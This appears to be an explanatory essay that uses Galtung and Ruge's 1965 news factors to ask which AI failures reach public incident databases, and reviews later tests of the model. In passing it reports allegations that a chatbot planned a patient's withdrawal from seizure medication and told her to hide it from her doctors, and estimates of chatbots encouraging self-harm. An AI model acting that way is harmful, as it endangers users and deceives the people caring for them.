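# Galtung and Ruge's news factors and which AI failures become public

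## How an AI failure reaches the public record

In 1965, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, two peace researchers working in Norway, proposed twelve news factors, which are features of an event that they thought raised its chance of becoming news. They were writing about foreign news, and their factors included negativity, a short time span, unexpectedness and the involvement of elites. The list is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because most public records of AI failures draw on the press. Two of the best-known records are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Editors compile the AIID from submitted reports, most of them news articles, while AIM uses language models to sort clusters of news articles.

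If newsrooms prefer sudden, harmful and famous failures, it is reasonable to suspect that such failures will fill these collections, whether or not they are typical of what goes wrong with AI. This is hard to check, partly because people disagree about what counts as an AI failure, and partly because many people can keep a failure from reaching a journalist.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and slow harms

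According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The two databases use different definitions.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains "implicated" with a but-for question: would this particular harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? The system need not be the main cause, and the editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true.

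*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides the definition behind the AIM. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

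A near miss is a failure that could have done harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while Atherton and McGregor count them as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's scheme, it is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

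In practice, classifications do not always follow either rule. In December 2026 the OECD monitor listed a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan, in which a fraudster used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for funeral money. Bank staff and police stepped in, and he lost nothing. This is a hazard by Perset and Aranda's wording, but the monitor's automatic label was "incident", with a note that the harm had been narrowly averted.

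Slow harm builds up gradually or spreads over many people, with no single dated event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

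In principle, the definitions allow for such cases. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. Atherton and McGregor accept an ongoing harm if editors can trace it to actual decisions or transactions. But they classify a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it as an "issue", a category they otherwise use for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. The credit-scoring model could therefore do damage for years without producing anything the editors could enter as an incident.

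### Six filters and one wrongful arrest

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
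6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

The case of Angela Lipps passed all six, though it took eight months. In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in the city of West Fargo, investigating a similar case, ran the photos on suspects' fake cards through facial recognition software. The result pointed to Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to Fargo. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that detectives in neighbouring Fargo received her name and wrongly assumed that the search had also covered the surveillance photos. This mattered because the person carrying a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she stayed in custody until December.

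Lipps could easily detect the error because she knew where she had been, but it took a defence lawyer with records placing her in Tennessee to persuade anyone else. Many AI failures have no such obvious victim. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 US users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. When they searched the AIID for that year, they found six individual cases. Their estimate relies on applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Most of those conversations presumably ended without injury, but nearly all of them took place where no third party could see them.

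A wrongful arrest becomes an AI incident when someone attributes it to AI, and the police hold most of the knowledge needed to do that. The charging documents in Lipps's case named facial recognition, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. But the US has no set standard on whether police must disclose that they used facial recognition, according to the privacy group EPIC. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2026, a bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her, but told police in two others only that she had been "recognized". The police then left facial recognition out of their warrant applications. The ACLU made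 her case public almost five years after the arrest.

Whether an AI failure is recorded depends on the institutions involved. Lipps had a court file because criminal procedure requires one, but a job applicant turned down by a screening tool may have only a rejection email.

Lipps's case became public through her lawyers, one of whom gave the charging documents to the press. Public coverage seems to have begun on 11 March 2026, and the earliest piece in the AIID's file is InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026). CNN, *The Guardian* and *The Independent* followed. Editors had clear reasons to want the story, which had a named and sympathetic victim, months in jail and an error that takes one sentence to explain.

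The AI Incident Database then took five days to record the case. Its entry, *Incident 1416* (2026), dates from 16 March and now has eight reports attached, one of which concerns layoffs at a contractor in Kenya and appears to be there by mistake. The case fit easily within the database's scope, since the entry describes a specific event and a plain harm. If a detective had checked Lipps's whereabouts and dropped the lead, the same false match would have hurt nobody, and probably no one outside the police would have heard of it.

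The filters do not always operate in order. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, learned only on 19 March that the match had come from West Fargo's software and not from a state database. By then the story had been in the news for eight days and in the AIID for three. The publicity came before a full account of what went wrong, and may well have prompted that account.

### Who decides at each filter

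A failure's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in a given public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that biases at the successive filters multiply, so this probability is the product of the chances of passing each of the six filters, given that the failure passed the ones before. A failure with a 90% chance at every filter reaches the record about 53% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at every filter reaches it less than 2% of the time.

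Journalists control only part of how an AI failure reaches the public record. Victims, or engineers and auditors who can read the system's logs, usually detect the failure. Whoever ran the system (a company, a hospital, a police force) controls attribution and recording, sometimes along with a court that can compel them to explain. Disclosure requires someone to hand the story over and a journalist to want it. The AIID's contributors and the AIM's software then capture the failure, working mainly from what newsrooms have already published. The database's editors, or its classifier, determine whether it is in scope.

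Galtung and Ruge's model concerns the journalist's choice, so it applies directly to disclosure and indirectly to capture, but it explains little about the other four filters. If slow harms are scarce in the AIID, the reason may be that editors find them dull. It may also be that nobody noticed the harms or could connect them to an algorithm, in which case changing what journalists find newsworthy would not make them public.

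Reporters sometimes do the attribution themselves. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) used records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations that had involved facial recognition, and found that the authorities had routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Other failures reach a database with no journalist involved. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database featured entries based on a research organisation's own account of AI agents attacking its website, a Japanese city's notice about a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall, and a New York hospital's letter to its patients.

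### What a count of incidents measures

The counts are rising. The AIID gained 101 incident numbers in August to October 2025, going by Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 in May to July 2026, going by Atherton's roundup of August 2026. The AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, and about 19,660 by early December. It is tempting to conclude that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. The trouble is that a raw count mixes three quantities:

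reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Any of the three can raise the count even if the other two stay the same or fall.

The amount of use and the rate of harm can move in opposite directions, as they appear to have done with automated vehicles. US rules oblige companies to report certain crashes, so the reported share should be fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that annual mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, partly from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had announced, so the exact rates are unreliable. They are more confident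 about the direction, and after allowing for the uncertainty they estimate a 91% probability that driving increased while harm per mile fell.

The share of incidents that are reported can be very low, and it can change. US surveys from 2005 to 2017, which Mengesha and colleagues cite in a case study of deepfake scams, suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 9.6%, complaints would double even if the number of victims stayed the same. The OECD says on the front page of its incident monitor, the AIM, that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor's total may similarly be growing partly because journalists are writing more about AI in general.

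### Why published cases are not enough

Suppose a database holds 100 failures, 90 of them sudden and 10 slow. It could come from a world with 900 sudden failures and 100 slow ones, where the press has no preference and covers a tenth of each. It could also come from a world with 100 sudden failures and 1,000 slow ones, where the press covers 90% of the sudden ones and 1% of the slow ones. Reading the entries cannot show which world produced them, because the two worlds differ only in the failures that nobody published.

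A researcher could tell them apart by checking news coverage against a baseline, a list of events compiled independently of the press. The US crash reports can serve as one, since companies must file them whether or not reporters are interested. The researcher can then ask which crashes made the news and how they differed from the rest.

Most uses of AI have no such public list. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. The EU's rules do not require the reports to be published, and the two state laws cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious events. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

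The claim that negative, sudden and elite-involving failures dominate the public record because of how news works remains a hypothesis. Testing it means answering several narrower questions. How well has the 1965 model held up in later tests on ordinary news? Do severe AI failures get more coverage than mild ones, and do near misses get any? Do slow harms stay out of the news, or are they reported once a lawsuit or a leaked document ties them to a specific date? Does a failure at a famous company get more attention than the same failure at an obscure one, after adjusting for the famous company's larger number of users? Do several news factors together make coverage more likely than one alone? How much selection do the databases add to that of the press? What do records that never depended on journalists show instead, and how well can anyone estimate what all these sources miss?

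## The twelve news factors and the 1965 study

The news-factor model grew out of a Norwegian report, Galtung and Ruge's *Presentasjonen av utenriksnyheter* (1961), on the news from Cuba and the Congo in July 1960. *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) added a crisis in Cyprus and a general theory of how events become news. In *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, Galtung (2020) recalled wondering why a few of the enormous number of events happening at any moment become news, and why so many of those few are bad for somebody.

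Galtung and Ruge described a chain in which the media perceive events and form an image of them, then readers perceive that image and form their own. The 1965 article deals only with the media's part.

### The radio dial and eight factors

Galtung and Ruge compared the world to an enormous set of radio stations, all broadcasting at once, because something is always happening to everyone. A listener who spins the dial quickly hears only noise, and has to stay on one station for a while to make sense of a programme. Since nobody can listen to everything, Galtung and Ruge asked what makes a listener stop at a particular station.

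Galtung and Ruge drew eight factors from this metaphor and described them as little more than common-sense psychology. The AI examples here illustrate the factors and are not evidence for them.

1. Frequency is the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning, not how often it happens. The closer this time is to the rhythm of the news medium, the likelier the event is to become news. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper, while the building of a dam goes unnoticed until the inauguration. A fatal robotaxi crash fits as well, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot does not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, warns that its own data probably undercount such harms.

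2. Threshold is the strength an event needs before anyone records it. Its subfactors are absolute intensity and intensity increase, so a story can qualify by being big or by suddenly getting bigger. One case on the front page of the AIID, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns an Australian patient whose AI medical scribe falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. A wrong appointment date would probably have fallen below the threshold.

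3. Unambiguity means that an event has one clear meaning, or only a few. In the case of Angela Lipps, readers could agree that the facial recognition match was wrong.

4. Meaningfulness has two subfactors, cultural proximity and relevance. People notice what is culturally familiar, but a distant event can still matter to them if it has implications for their own lives. The attacker who stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024 reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it, which gives the case some relevance wherever people use ChatGPT.

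5. Consonance is the fit between an event and what people already have in mind. The subfactors are predictability (they expect it) and demand (they want it). In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added two cases, days apart, of American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track a wife or lover. Both match a fear of surveillance that many readers already hold.

6. Unexpectedness covers events that are unpredictable or scarce. One of the failures that Mengesha and colleagues consider very likely to enter a public database is an American chatbot producing a shocking output that goes viral.

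7. Continuity means that a subject stays in the news once it has made headlines, even if later developments are much weaker. Mousicos (2023), in *AI Gone Wrong*, started a running list of AI errors for the website Tech.co, and the site was still updating it in October 2026. A small new error now has a ready-made place to appear.

8. Composition refers to the mix of stories on a page or in a broadcast. Editors want balance, so if a technology page is full of AI product launches, a minor AI failure may get in because it is different.

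Consonance and unexpectedness seem to contradict each other. Galtung and Ruge answer that familiarity and expectation define a large set of candidates, and that the most surprising among them have the best chance of becoming news. An AI scribe that invents a drug habit is an example, because people expect a scribe to make mistakes but not one like that. The answer is sensible, but it makes the two factors hard to test, because someone looking back at a published story can nearly always find something expected and something unexpected in it.

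### Four factors for the north-western world

Galtung and Ruge expected those eight factors to vary little between cultures. They added four that they considered culture-bound and important at least in the north-western part of the world. In *Preface*, a foreword to a book about the media, Galtung says he later concentrated on these four.

9. Elite nations: events that concern powerful countries are likelier to become news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, lists among its limitations that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors.

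10. Elite people: so are events that concern powerful or famous individuals. In September 2026 the OECD monitor's list of incidents and hazards included a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. The same warning from a junior analyst would probably have gone unreported.

11. Personification: an event is likelier to become news if people can see it as the work of specific individuals. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. This gives journalists a person to write about on each side.

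12. Negativity: the worse an event's consequences, the likelier it is to become news. Wan's parents allege that a chatbot drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she then died.

Galtung and Ruge found the interest in elites unsurprising, because elites' actions usually have larger consequences, at least in the short run. Elites can also stand in for everybody else. A story about a king's birthday contains much that is true of any birthday, but an editor would struggle to choose an ordinary person's birthday to cover.

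Galtung and Ruge found personification more puzzling, since a journalist could equally present an event as the product of social forces. They offered five explanations. The culture may credit individuals with free will, and readers may need someone to identify with or against. People act within a time span that suits a newspaper, whereas structures are hard to tie to a particular date. Personification may also follow from the interest in elites. Finally, people are easier to cover, because photographers can take pictures of people but not of structures, and one interview can be enough for a story about a person. Galtung and Ruge did not choose between these explanations and suspected that they reinforce one another. They also gave four explanations for negativity, mostly based on the other factors.

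Galtung and Ruge also speculated about how the culture-bound factors might differ elsewhere. A socialist country's press might explain events through structures and prefer positive news about itself, while staying negative about Western powers. They had little evidence for this. One footnote gives impressions from three months of reading a Moroccan newspaper, *Le Petit Marocain*, which put news of Moroccan progress on its first page and French murder and decadence on its second. Another study they cite found signs of personification in the Soviet press, where their scheme would suggest structural explanations.

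There is now better evidence that negativity depends on where the newsroom is. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to label the sentiment of English-language articles from 12 news organisations. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13–15% for articles from China, India and the Middle East. For North American articles on other subjects, the figure was 41%, so the negativity is not specific to AI. The study covers only what the outlets published, so it cannot be used to determine how much of the difference comes from choosing bad events and how much from reporting ordinary events negatively.

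### Selection, distortion and replication

Galtung and Ruge distinguished selection from distortion. Selection means that the more factors an event satisfies, the more likely journalists are to register it as news. Distortion means that they then emphasize whatever made the event newsworthy. Both processes happen again at every step between the event and the reader, which Galtung and Ruge called replication.

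Coverage of the lawsuit over Wan's death gives an example of distortion. The summary of an International Business Times UK article says that her parents are "alleging" what the chatbot did, but the headline states as fact that ChatGPT coached a patient off her medication. The headline makes the story seem less ambiguous than the evidence does.

Replication matters because small preferences can compound into a large one, even if no single editor strongly prefers bad news. A foreign story in the 1960s might pass through seven or eight steps, from the reporter through several offices of a press agency to the news editor and the person laying out the page. A newspaper with its own correspondent needed only two. If, to use invented numbers, every step favoured negative events over positive ones by 1.5 to 1, the preference would be about 2.3 to 1 after two steps and about 26 to 1 after eight.

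Galtung and Ruge did note that a long chain has one advantage, because agencies have more material to select from. They also assumed that readers, diplomats and people in general select and distort much as journalists do. If that is right, a database that editors compile from news articles adds at least one more step of selection and distortion.

### Scores, pairs and compensation

To work out how the factors combine, Galtung and Ruge made the simplifying assumption that an event either satisfies a factor or does not. Its newsworthiness score is then the number of factors it satisfies, from 0 to 12.

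The additivity hypothesis is that the higher an event scores on the factors, the more likely it is to become news, and even to make headlines. Galtung and Ruge picked out some pairs of factors as especially powerful. For example, negative news about elite nations amounts to great-power conflict, and negative news about individuals amounts to scandal. In his later retelling, Galtung scored two deaths on the four culture-bound factors alone. The assassination of John F. Kennedy satisfies all four, because it was a negative event in which somebody's action killed an elite person in an elite nation. Nelson Mandela's death satisfies only two, because it was negative and he was an elite person, but South Africa was not an elite nation and nobody caused his death.

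But an event can become news without satisfying every factor. Suppose editors accept any event that satisfies at least six of the twelve. There are 12! / (6! × 6!) = 924 ways to satisfy exactly six, and two stories can both qualify without sharing a factor. Galtung and Ruge thought this variety might explain why the public does not notice the factors.

Under the complementarity hypothesis, a news event that is low on one factor will tend to be high on another, because one factor can compensate for another. The twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair gives a separate hypothesis. For instance, the less personal an event is, the more negative it has to be to make the news, which is why earthquakes are reported even when there is no one to blame. Likewise, ordinary people in a distant country should appear in the news less often than ordinary people nearby, because they lack both fame and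 proximity.

The third hypothesis, exclusion, is that events satisfying very few or none of the factors will not become news. The harm done by the credit-scoring model that Mengesha and colleagues imagined satisfies almost none of them. It is slow and ambiguous, it affects nobody famous, and no individual is obviously responsible for it.

### Three crises in four Norwegian newspapers

Galtung and Ruge tested part of this theory on news coverage of three crises. The coverage of Cuba and the Congo came from July 1960, when Cuba was confiscating American and British oil refineries and the newly independent Congo faced an army mutiny, Belgian military intervention and the secession of its province of Katanga. The coverage of Cyprus came from March and early April 1964, when Greek and Turkish Cypriots were fighting and the United Nations (UN) was assembling a peacekeeping force.

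Galtung and Ruge chose four Oslo newspapers: a radical and a conservative morning paper, and a radical and a conservative afternoon paper. A finding that held in all four would be more convincing than one that held in four similar papers. They left out the country's largest newspaper, partly because including it would have meant considerable extra work and partly because its politics were less distinct.

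This gave them 1,262 press cuttings, of which 423 concerned the Congo, 174 Cuba and 665 Cyprus. About 91% were news reports, and the rest were mostly editorials and longer articles. They recorded which countries and ranks of people appeared in each cutting, whether it reported something negative or positive, and whether its focus was economic, political, social or cultural.

The newspapers had written little of this news themselves. Their own correspondents accounted for 2% of the news reports on the Congo, 1% on Cuba and 7% on Cyprus. Galtung and Ruge calculated that four foreign agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied about 95% of the news reports and so about 87% of all the cuttings. All four agencies had their headquarters in the United States, Britain or France. The study is therefore more about the international supply of news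 to Oslo than about the taste of Norwegian editors. Because the four newspapers drew on largely the same suppliers, they were also not four independent tests.

### What the cuttings showed

The tests concern complementarity. Galtung and Ruge reasoned that news of a country culturally distant from Norway should make up for the distance by involving people of higher rank. They compared each of two distant countries with the Western power in the same crisis. The percentages are shares of news reports, and a report could mention several ranks.

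| Who appears | Congo | Belgium | Gap (points) | Cuba | United States | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | 47% | 15% | +32 | 53% | 23% | +30 |
| Other elites | 50% | 40% | +10 | 47% | 39% | +8 |
| Ordinary people | 30% | 35% | −5 | 24% | 6% | +18 |

The gap should shrink as rank falls. Each crisis allows three comparisons between ranks, and five of the six matched the prediction. In the exception, ordinary Cubans had a larger lead over ordinary Americans than Cuban elites had over American elites. Galtung and Ruge suggested that ordinary Americans were scarce because nationalising companies is abstract and produces fewer human stories than open conflict.

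Cyprus was harder to analyse because at least five parties were involved. The British, whom Galtung and Ruge treated as the closest to Norwegian readers, were the only party whose members appeared more often the lower their rank. Their top leaders appeared in 5% of reports, other elites in 12% and ordinary people in 15%. Newspapers mentioned ordinary people on the island fairly often, but only 2 of the 612 news reports quoted any of them.

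Galtung and Ruge next predicted that news about lower-ranked people would be more negative. They scored each negative cutting −1 and each positive one +1, left out the unclear ones, and took the average. With 80 negative cuttings and 35 positive ones, for example, the average is (−80 + 35) / 115, or about −0.39. For Britain, it fell from +0.39 for top leaders to −0.20 for other elites and −0.33 for ordinary people.

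Galtung and Ruge did this for nine national groups. Comparing the three ranks in pairs within each group gives 27 results, and 23 went in the predicted direction. All three ranks were in the predicted order in six of the nine groups, whereas random ordering would achieve this in one or two. This is a fairly strong pattern, though the groups often appeared in the same stories, and Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that the 27 comparisons are not independent. The exceptions involved Cuban, American and Turkish leaders, who were threatening or punishing one another's side. Galtung and Ruge offered that explanation but noted that special circumstances can explain away any exception.

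They also looked at who caused the events, not just who appeared in the story. For this, they merged top leaders with other elites and split the Cypriots into three groups, which made ten groups in all. In every group, lower-ranking people who caused events had a more negative record than elites who did. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points for Americans to 51 for Cypriots whose community the reports did not specify.

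The results were mixed for the prediction that distant nations get more negative news. Among the reports that named a cause, 91% were negative for the Congolese and 76% for the Belgians, as expected, but 96% were negative for the Americans and only 79% for the Cubans. Galtung and Ruge concluded that they had neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis. Their sample was also badly suited to testing it, because it included Western countries only where they were involved in a crisis and left out the plentiful other news Norwegian readers were getting from Britain and the United States.

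The last prediction was that a distant event must be more relevant to the reader's own world to be reported. More than half of the reports on each crisis dealt with relations between what the study called the "colony" and the "motherland", while few covered social or cultural subjects. Galtung and Ruge read this as support. However, all three crises took place far from Norway, so there was no nearby crisis for comparison, and the crises were arguably in large part about relations with a dominant power.

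### What the study left untested

Additivity, the simplest of the hypotheses, was never tested. A test would require scoring a set of events, including those that no newspaper covered, and checking whether events with higher scores were more likely to be reported. Galtung and Ruge had only cuttings of published stories, and they did not give even those a total score. They thought it "hardly necessary" to do a count to show that stories with their most powerful pairs of factors make up a good share of the news.

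Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had no baseline of events to compare with the coverage. Their appendices list the main events of each crisis from a reference work, *Keesing's Contemporary Archives*, but they did not check which of these events the newspapers had ignored. Most of the results therefore have a second explanation. Congolese leaders may have dominated the news because editors prefer leaders, or because they dominated events in July 1960. Joye, Heinrich and Wöhlert (2016), in *50 years of Galtung and Ruge*, cite the media scholar Hjarvard for this objection. Similarly, ordinary people may appear in bad news because bad things happen to them in a civil conflict.

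Galtung and Ruge did not test several of the factors, including frequency, threshold, unexpectedness and personification. The lack of a test for frequency matters for AI failures, because the idea that sudden events crowd out slow ones rests on that factor. Their 1965 article supports it only with an argument that uses murders and dams as examples.

It is also unclear what could count against the theory. If an event with many factors becomes news, that fits additivity, and if an event with few does, complementarity can usually explain it by a factor that made up for the rest. Karl Erik Rosengren's *International News*, published in the same journal in 1974, objected that the theory as a whole may be difficult or impossible to disprove, and that most attempts to test it had neglected data from outside the media.

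Galtung and Ruge acknowledged the study's limits themselves. They wrote that the proper test would be to observe journalists at work, that the three crises they studied were too special to represent foreign news, and that the article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates the presence of these factors". Joye and colleagues argue that later scholars tended to forget these disclaimers as the article became a classic.

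### Advice to counteract all twelve

Galtung also complained that the Western news industry had mistaken the article's warning for a set of instructions. He said this in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Academic Who Defined News Principles, Galtung Says Journalists Are Too Negative* (2019), an interview that first appeared in *The Guardian*.

The 1965 text supports him. Galtung and Ruge feared that the factors together would make distant countries look dangerous, unchanging and important only for their links to great powers. Their advice was to "try and counteract all twelve factors", with a remedy for each:

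- Against frequency, journalists should learn to report long-term developments and give more background.
- Threshold and unexpectedness call for occasional reports on the trivial, the predictable and the frequent.
- Complex and ambiguous events deserve more space, even if nobody can yet interpret them.
- To weaken the pull of proximity, newspapers in different countries could exchange local columns.
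- Journalists should study their own stereotypes, so that they notice when a story appeals to them only because it fits.
- Follow-ups should continue after a gap, since readers often hear that something went wrong but not what anyone did about it.
- Editors should watch for stories that get in only to balance the page.
- Non-elite nations, non-elite people, impersonal causes and positive events should all get more coverage.

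Galtung and Ruge did not expect their recommendations to solve everything. The factors might still have a combined effect after newsrooms had weakened each one. Elite newspapers already tried to follow many of the recommendations, but their readers were mainly elites, so better foreign coverage there could widen the gap between well-informed readers and everyone else. Galtung and Ruge therefore wanted the same style of reporting to reach a much broader public.

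## What later tests of the model found

In *On the Structure of Foreign News* (1969), Raymond F. Smith compared *The New York Times*'s coverage of relations between India and China with official correspondence between the two governments. The correspondence was a partial substitute for the baseline that Galtung and Ruge lacked. It contained only what the governments chose to put in writing, but no news editor had selected its contents. The results supported four of the six hypotheses Smith tested.

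The sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren argued in 1970, and again in *International News* in 1974, that a proper test of the model needs "extra-media data". Joye and colleagues explain that he wanted researchers to compare a universe of events with a universe of news.

Complementarity is especially hard to test without such data. Rosengren objected that two factors may be negatively correlated in the news simply because they are in the world. Requiring a minimum score for each story can also produce the correlation. Suppose 400 events divide evenly into four groups: negative with elites, negative without elites, positive with elites and positive without elites. Editors print every event that is negative, involves elites, or both, which gives 300 stories. Half of the stories about elites are then negative, compared with all of the stories about everyone else. This looks like complementarity, but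 it follows from the minimum score. Finding the pattern in press cuttings therefore adds little to the simpler additivity hypothesis.

Rosengren ran his own tests on the coverage of parliamentary elections, which take place whether or not foreign newspapers report them. He concluded that Galtung and Ruge's theory was largely psychological and belonged within a wider economic and political one. According to Joye and colleagues' review, several later researchers agreed and treated trade and economic development as the main influences on which countries get into the news.

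### Demonstrations and police records

*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) used police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 as a baseline for comparison with coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and three national television networks. The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's estimated size and its importance to issues the media were already following.

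*Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German article, reports 1,209 officially approved demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. Most got no coverage, and more than half had fewer than 25 participants. Demonstrations were more likely to be covered if they involved violence or the prospect of it, and in 1991 also if they were connected with the Gulf War. The selection criteria were fairly stable between the two years, although the favoured issues changed.

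Galtung and Ruge's threshold factor covers the size of a demonstration, and their continuity factor covers its connection with a running story. Size is a property of the event itself, but continuity depends on what else reporters are writing about, so the same march could be news in one month and not in another. McCarthy and colleagues found signs that television had become more sensitive to these cycles of attention by 1991.

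### Disasters and competing news

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, investigated whether this was typical. Their baseline was EM-DAT, an international database that includes a disaster if at least 10 people died, at least 100 were affected, or there was a declaration of emergency or an appeal for international help. They searched the archives of the networks' evening news for 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and found that the networks had covered about 10%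 of them.

To measure competition, Eisensee and Strömberg recorded how many minutes each broadcast spent on its top three stories. They took the median for each day and averaged it over the 40 days after a disaster. They also checked whether the disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, which don't affect how bad a flood is. The average chance of coverage was 10%. An extra 2.4 minutes on the top stories reduced that chance by 4 percentage points, and the Olympics reduced it by about 5.

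Coverage also depended on the disaster itself. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points, but ten times as many people injured, homeless or in need of help raised it by only 3 points. American officials deciding whether to send relief responded about equally to both numbers, so the networks' focus on deaths reflected more than a general interest in serious events.

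Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated that a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one. By their estimate, a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe. The differences in probability are less extreme than these ratios suggest. If ten times as many deaths raises the chance of coverage by 10 percentage points, a ratio of 40 corresponds to about 16 points and a ratio of 40,000 to about 46.

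Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

Joye had earlier used the same database to study four Belgian newspapers between 1986 and 2006. That study also included technological disasters. The newspapers ignored 70.8% of the disasters. About eight in ten of the disasters took place in Africa, Asia or Latin America, but disasters in Europe got half of the space. A disaster's severity and its proximity to Belgium both affected whether the newspapers covered it, while the amount of coverage depended mainly on proximity.

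EM-DAT is a good baseline but is not entirely independent of journalism, because one of its sources is the news agency Agence France-Presse. The database does prefer figures from the United Nations, governments and several other bodies. A disaster that no official counted and no news agency reported would probably be missing from both the database and the news.

### What people die of

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with newspaper coverage of them. *Charting Death*, a later project on the same question, quotes their main finding that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but there were about three times as many articles about homicide. Homicide therefore received nearly 3,000 times as many articles per death as disease. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long as those on deaths from diseases and accidents.

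Owen Shen, a student in San Diego, made *Charting Death* using the article databases of *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. According to Nieman Lab (2019), he estimated that homicide got 31 times the coverage its death toll would suggest, terrorism got 3,900 times, and heart disease got about a tenth.

A more recent comparison, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), covers *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease causes 29% of American deaths but received 4.1% of *The New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death, according to Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025). Terrorism causes less than 0.001% of deaths but received 18% of that coverage. Homicide took up 52% of the coverage on Fox News. In a note on the method, *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the team never expected the shares to match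 and wanted readers to know about the media's bias towards the exceptional.

Negativity cannot explain much of this gap, since death from heart disease is also bad news. Homicide and terrorism are more unexpected, happen quickly, and involve someone to blame. Because these features occur together, the comparison cannot show which of them attracts journalists. The comparison also measures shares of attention, not the selection of individual events. A single terrorist attack can produce hundreds of articles, and one article about a new heart drug may be relevant to a large number of deaths.

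### British newspapers and the longer lists

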